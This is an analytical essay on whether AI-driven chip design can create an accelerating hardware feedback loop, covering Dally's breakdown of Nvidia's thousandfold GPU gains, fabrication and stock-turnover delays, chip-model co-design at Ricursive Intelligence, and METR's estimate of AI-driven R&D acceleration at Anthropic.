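Nvidia's GPUs became about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in the ten years to 2022. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* gives Dally's breakdown of the gain. The last column is a rough judgment of what remains, based mostly on Dally's later remarks.

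| Source | Gain | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | Two more halvings from 4 bits to 1, both difficult |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 times | About 11% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 times | Small gains from each new node |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | More, if AI models can tolerate more zeros |

Cutting instruction overhead is the clearest case of a source of efficiency gains that is nearly used up. A GPU spends energy on fetching and decoding every instruction. According to Dally's 2023 slides, this overhead was originally 20 times the energy of the arithmetic, because each instruction did only one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia then added instructions that multiply small matrices, so that one instruction covers 128 operations, and the overhead fell to 22% of the arithmetic energy. In his lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished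 Speaker Series*, Dally put it at about 11% for current GPUs, so removing all of it would let a GPU do only about 11% more arithmetic with the same energy.

Chips can still gain from shorter numbers, but each step is getting harder. Nvidia's 4-bit format works partly because every group of 16 numbers has its own scale factor. The hardware also cuts off the few very large values, which leaves more of the format's 16 possible values for the far more common small numbers. Dally said this makes four bits almost as good as six. Each scale factor takes 8 bits, or half a bit per number, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would use 2.5 bits per number, a saving of 44% rather than 50%. Dally thinks designers can go well below four bits, and even below one bit per number on average with clever coding, but he also said "some of the easy things have been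 mined".

Nvidia took years to exploit sparsity. Many of the numbers in a neural network are close to zero, and removing them hardly affects the answers, but chips work best on regular patterns. Dally said he had published numerous papers on approaches that turned out to be bad ideas. The approach that worked forces two of every four numbers to be zero, so the hardware can skip a fixed number of them. Forcing three of every four to be zero would double the gain again, provided the models stayed accurate.

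Manufacturing has contributed little. Dally measured only a threefold gain in performance per watt from the move from 28 nanometers to 4, not the sevenfold gain those figures suggest. NUS (2026), the university that hosted the lecture, quotes him as saying that more of the gains now come from architecture. His newer total of a 5,000-fold gain includes a doubling that Nvidia got by putting two large dies in each Blackwell GPU. That uses twice as much silicon, so it doesn't help when wafer supply is the limit.

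Dally hopes Nvidia can keep doubling performance with every GPU generation. If a generation takes two years, performance would grow 32 times in ten years, far less than the thousandfold gain of the previous decade. AI could raise that rate, but it would have to come up with something like the matrix instruction or a new number format. Smaller adders won't be enough, and no published result from AI chip design is comparable to those ideas.

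### When generations come closer together

Faster design might also make each step smaller. Factories and memory makers improve their products on their own schedules, so a team that starts its next chip sooner has fewer new parts to work with. Suppose half of the usual doubling depends on elapsed time and the other half on the design itself. With T as the number of months between generations, g becomes 2^(1/2 + T/40), which is still 2 when T is 20:

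| Speed of design work | Gain per generation | Gain per year | Gain per year if g stayed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 2.00 times | 52% | 52% |
| 2 times | 1.85 times | 61% | 71% |
| 10 times | 1.74 times | 75% | 101% |
| Unlimited | 1.71 times | 80% | 113% |

AI still speeds up progress, but by about half as much. If the whole gain depended on elapsed time, faster design would bring more releases but no extra progress.

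Nvidia's history suggests that good ideas matter more than the time between launches. The V100 launched only 13 months after the previous generation, yet Dally's slides show it as almost six times as fast, largely because it introduced the matrix instruction. An earlier step, from the K20X to the M40, raised speed by a factor of only 1.7. These are peak speeds, which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* describes as an upper bound, and real programs often gain less. A short gap between launches also doesn't mean that a chip was designed quickly, since the V100's designers presumably began work long before the previous chip came out.

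### Waiting for enough new chips

The first sample of a better chip adds almost nothing to the world's computing power. Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought allow 12 months for new chips to match the computing power of the existing stock. That would be right if, for example, the stock equaled two years of production, factories kept making the same number of chips, and each new chip did twice as much work as an old one.

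Adding those 12 months to the model's physical time makes a generation 32 months long, and instant design would shorten it only to 23 months. The growth rate could then rise by at most a factor of 1.4. Higher factory output would shorten the wait, but memory and power limit how quickly output can grow.

But an AI company doesn't have to wait for the whole stock to change. It can give its first new chips to the work that matters most, and a team of chip-design agents would need only a small share of them. Training benefits more slowly, as the 16-month wait for OpenAI's first model trained entirely on GB200 racks shows. The delay in the loop could therefore be a few weeks if better chips help mainly by running more agents, or more than a year if mainly by producing smarter ones.

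### Harder ideas and more researchers

Even if factories did not slow progress, each improvement might take more work to find than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort every decade to keep the same pace.

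The same figures can support the loop, even though they seem to count against it. At 6.8% a year, research effort takes about 42 years to grow 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Density doubled roughly every two years over that period, or about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density.

If AI did all the research, and its research effort doubled whenever chip density did, 32 times as much effort would be available after five doublings. The next doubling would require twice as much research as the first, so it would take a sixteenth of the time. In general, the loop accelerates when the research effort that better chips make possible grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

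Davidson and colleagues argue that each of their three loops could accelerate on its own, starting with software, which has the shortest delays. In the production loop, if AI and robots doubled the number of factories every three years, output would grow exponentially but at a constant rate. Growth would accelerate only if each doubling took less time than the last.

These arguments assume AI that can do nearly all the relevant work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* calls the case for acceleration more robust than most people realize. It makes the same assumption and doesn't try to predict when such AI will be ready. The assumption matters a great deal because Amdahl's law applies here too. If people still did a tenth of the research at their present speed, the research as a whole could go at most ten times faster.

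The calculation from Bloom and colleagues' figures is also too optimistic. Thirty-two times as many researchers rarely get an answer 32 times sooner, because some have to wait for others' results. Process engineers also have to test their ideas on real wafers. New nodes have arrived more slowly since 2018, and extra density now brings less performance than it used to. The historical returns were good enough for an accelerating loop, but the returns to the next doubling may be much worse than the average of the past 21 doublings.

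### Chips and models that evolve together

Goldie and Mirhoseini of AlphaChip founded Ricursive Intelligence to create this kind of loop. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, they argue that nobody can really design a model and a chip for each other, because new AI methods appear much faster than new chips and the model is out of date by the time the chip is ready. If chip design were much faster, they say, engineers could adjust both together and get more out of each generation. In terms of the mathematical model, Ricursive wants to raise g as well as s.

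Short number formats are a good example of what this can achieve. In Patel's interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer, who co-invented many of the methods behind today's language models, pointed out that researchers who don't know how much faster a low-precision chip could be have no reason to want one, because rounding numbers is a nuisance and adds risk. If a chip designer asks them, they will say they don't want it. Someone has to consider both the chip and the model to see that the extra speed is worth the lost precision. That trade produced the largest part of Dally's thousandfold gain.

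Dally thinks it is risky to fit a chip too closely to current models. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used an unusual form of attention, and a chip with an older form built into its circuits could not have taken advantage of it. Nvidia therefore keeps its GPUs programmable. Faster design would make specialization less risky, because engineers would not have to predict AI's needs as far ahead. Dean said they might have to look six to nine months ahead instead of two to two and a half years.

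That is probably too hopeful for a large chip. If the chip takes as long as Rubin to get from tape-out to data centers, then even if it were designed instantly, it would have to suit the models in use a year later. Customers also expect to use the chip for several years after that. Specialization makes the most sense for operations that nearly every model needs, as with the matrix instruction.

Some of this co-evolution already happens without AI. At Dally's lecture, an audience member raised the "hardware lottery", the tendency of researchers to favor algorithms that run well on the chips they have. Dally was happy with this because most researchers have Nvidia chips. Faster chip design could let algorithms influence the design of chips more often.

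Ricursive also wants to make companies "designless", meaning that a company with a large AI workload could order a custom chip without employing hundreds of designers, just as Nvidia sells chips without owning a factory. This could produce many more kinds of chip, each more efficient at its task. But they would compete for the same wafers and memory, so the total number of chips wouldn't rise.

Ricursive Intelligence has started with the AI side. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general-purpose version of the language model behind the company's chip-design platform. The model has 65 billion parameters and scores 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, compared with 56.4% for Nvidia's much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ricursive adapted the model's structure to the existing hardware on which the company trains and runs it, so the co-design went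 in only one direction. To complete the loop, Ricursive would have to show that a model like this can design a chip on which its successor works better.

### The months in the factory

Patel asked Dean and Shazeer whether better chips and algorithms might make each new level of Gemini arrive sooner than the last, with the gap shrinking from two years to six months, then three months, then one. Shazeer said such an explosion would "quite possibly" happen. Dean said a chip takes roughly 18 months to design and TSMC then needs about four months to make it. He would like a few people and an automated search to do the work of 150 engineers, so that manufacturing takes up most of the remaining time.

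Dean's figures allow a much larger speedup than the others because they leave out most of what happens after the first chips come back:

| Basis | Design | Physical time | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's figures | 18 months | 4 months | 5.5 times |
| Large GPU, with Rubin's year after tape-out | 24 months | 12 months | 3 times |
| Jalapeño, up to first silicon | 9 months | 11 months | 1.8 times |
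| Jalapeño, with a year to build up stock | 9 months | 23 months | 1.4 times |

None of these allows Patel's sequence to reach one month. Dean himself said the most advanced chips take three to five months to make, and that the time is growing because newer nodes have more layers of metal wiring. He suggested designing the hardware so that engineers can just plug in the finished chips, which would save time after the chips leave the factory.

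If physical steps take up most of the time, AI can still help with them, for instance by improving factory scheduling and simulations. Patel noted that a large training run takes about as long as fabrication, so a company could do both at the same time, and Dean agreed this was potentially possible. The next model might then be ready to run on the new chip as soon as it arrives.

Dally's long-term plan for GPUs, which he described in his lecture, would allow some improvements without manufacturing new chips. The GPU would have fixed memory, networks and programmable cores, alongside blocks whose circuits can be reconfigured. A compiler would choose which parts of a program should get their own circuits and configure the blocks for them. AI could then improve circuits in chips already in a data center, and the physical step would take almost no time. However, reconfigurable circuits are usually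 larger and slower than fixed ones, and they can't add memory or faster links. Dally said Nvidia is still a long way from building such a GPU.

### Software needs no factory

A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as engineers install it, so a 10% gain in efficiency benefits every chip that runs the program. By contrast, if a new chip is 10% better and replaces a twentieth of the stock each month, total computing power rises by only 0.5% in the first month. Algorithms can also improve by large factors. In his lecture, Dally said that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet beat its predecessor VGG in 2014 with about a tenth of the operations.

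AI already has a visible effect on this kind of work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. For comparison, instant design in the Jalapeño example would make chip performance grow 1.8 times as fast.

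The estimate is uncertain partly because outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The figure also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Still, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

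Software research still needs hardware. Shazeer said that experiments at the largest scale don't speed up, because researchers can run only one at a time and then have to work out why it succeeded or failed. Dean replied that more and better hardware is a good solution. If AI researchers produce ideas faster than existing chips can test them, the supply of chips will limit the software loop too, and better chips will become more valuable.

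Faster software progress can also speed up chip design long before any new chip arrives. A better model raises s for every project still in the design stage, even if the model runs on the same GPUs as the old one. Chip design could therefore keep getting faster for several years, mostly because of better AI software, while the hardware feedback loop remains weak.
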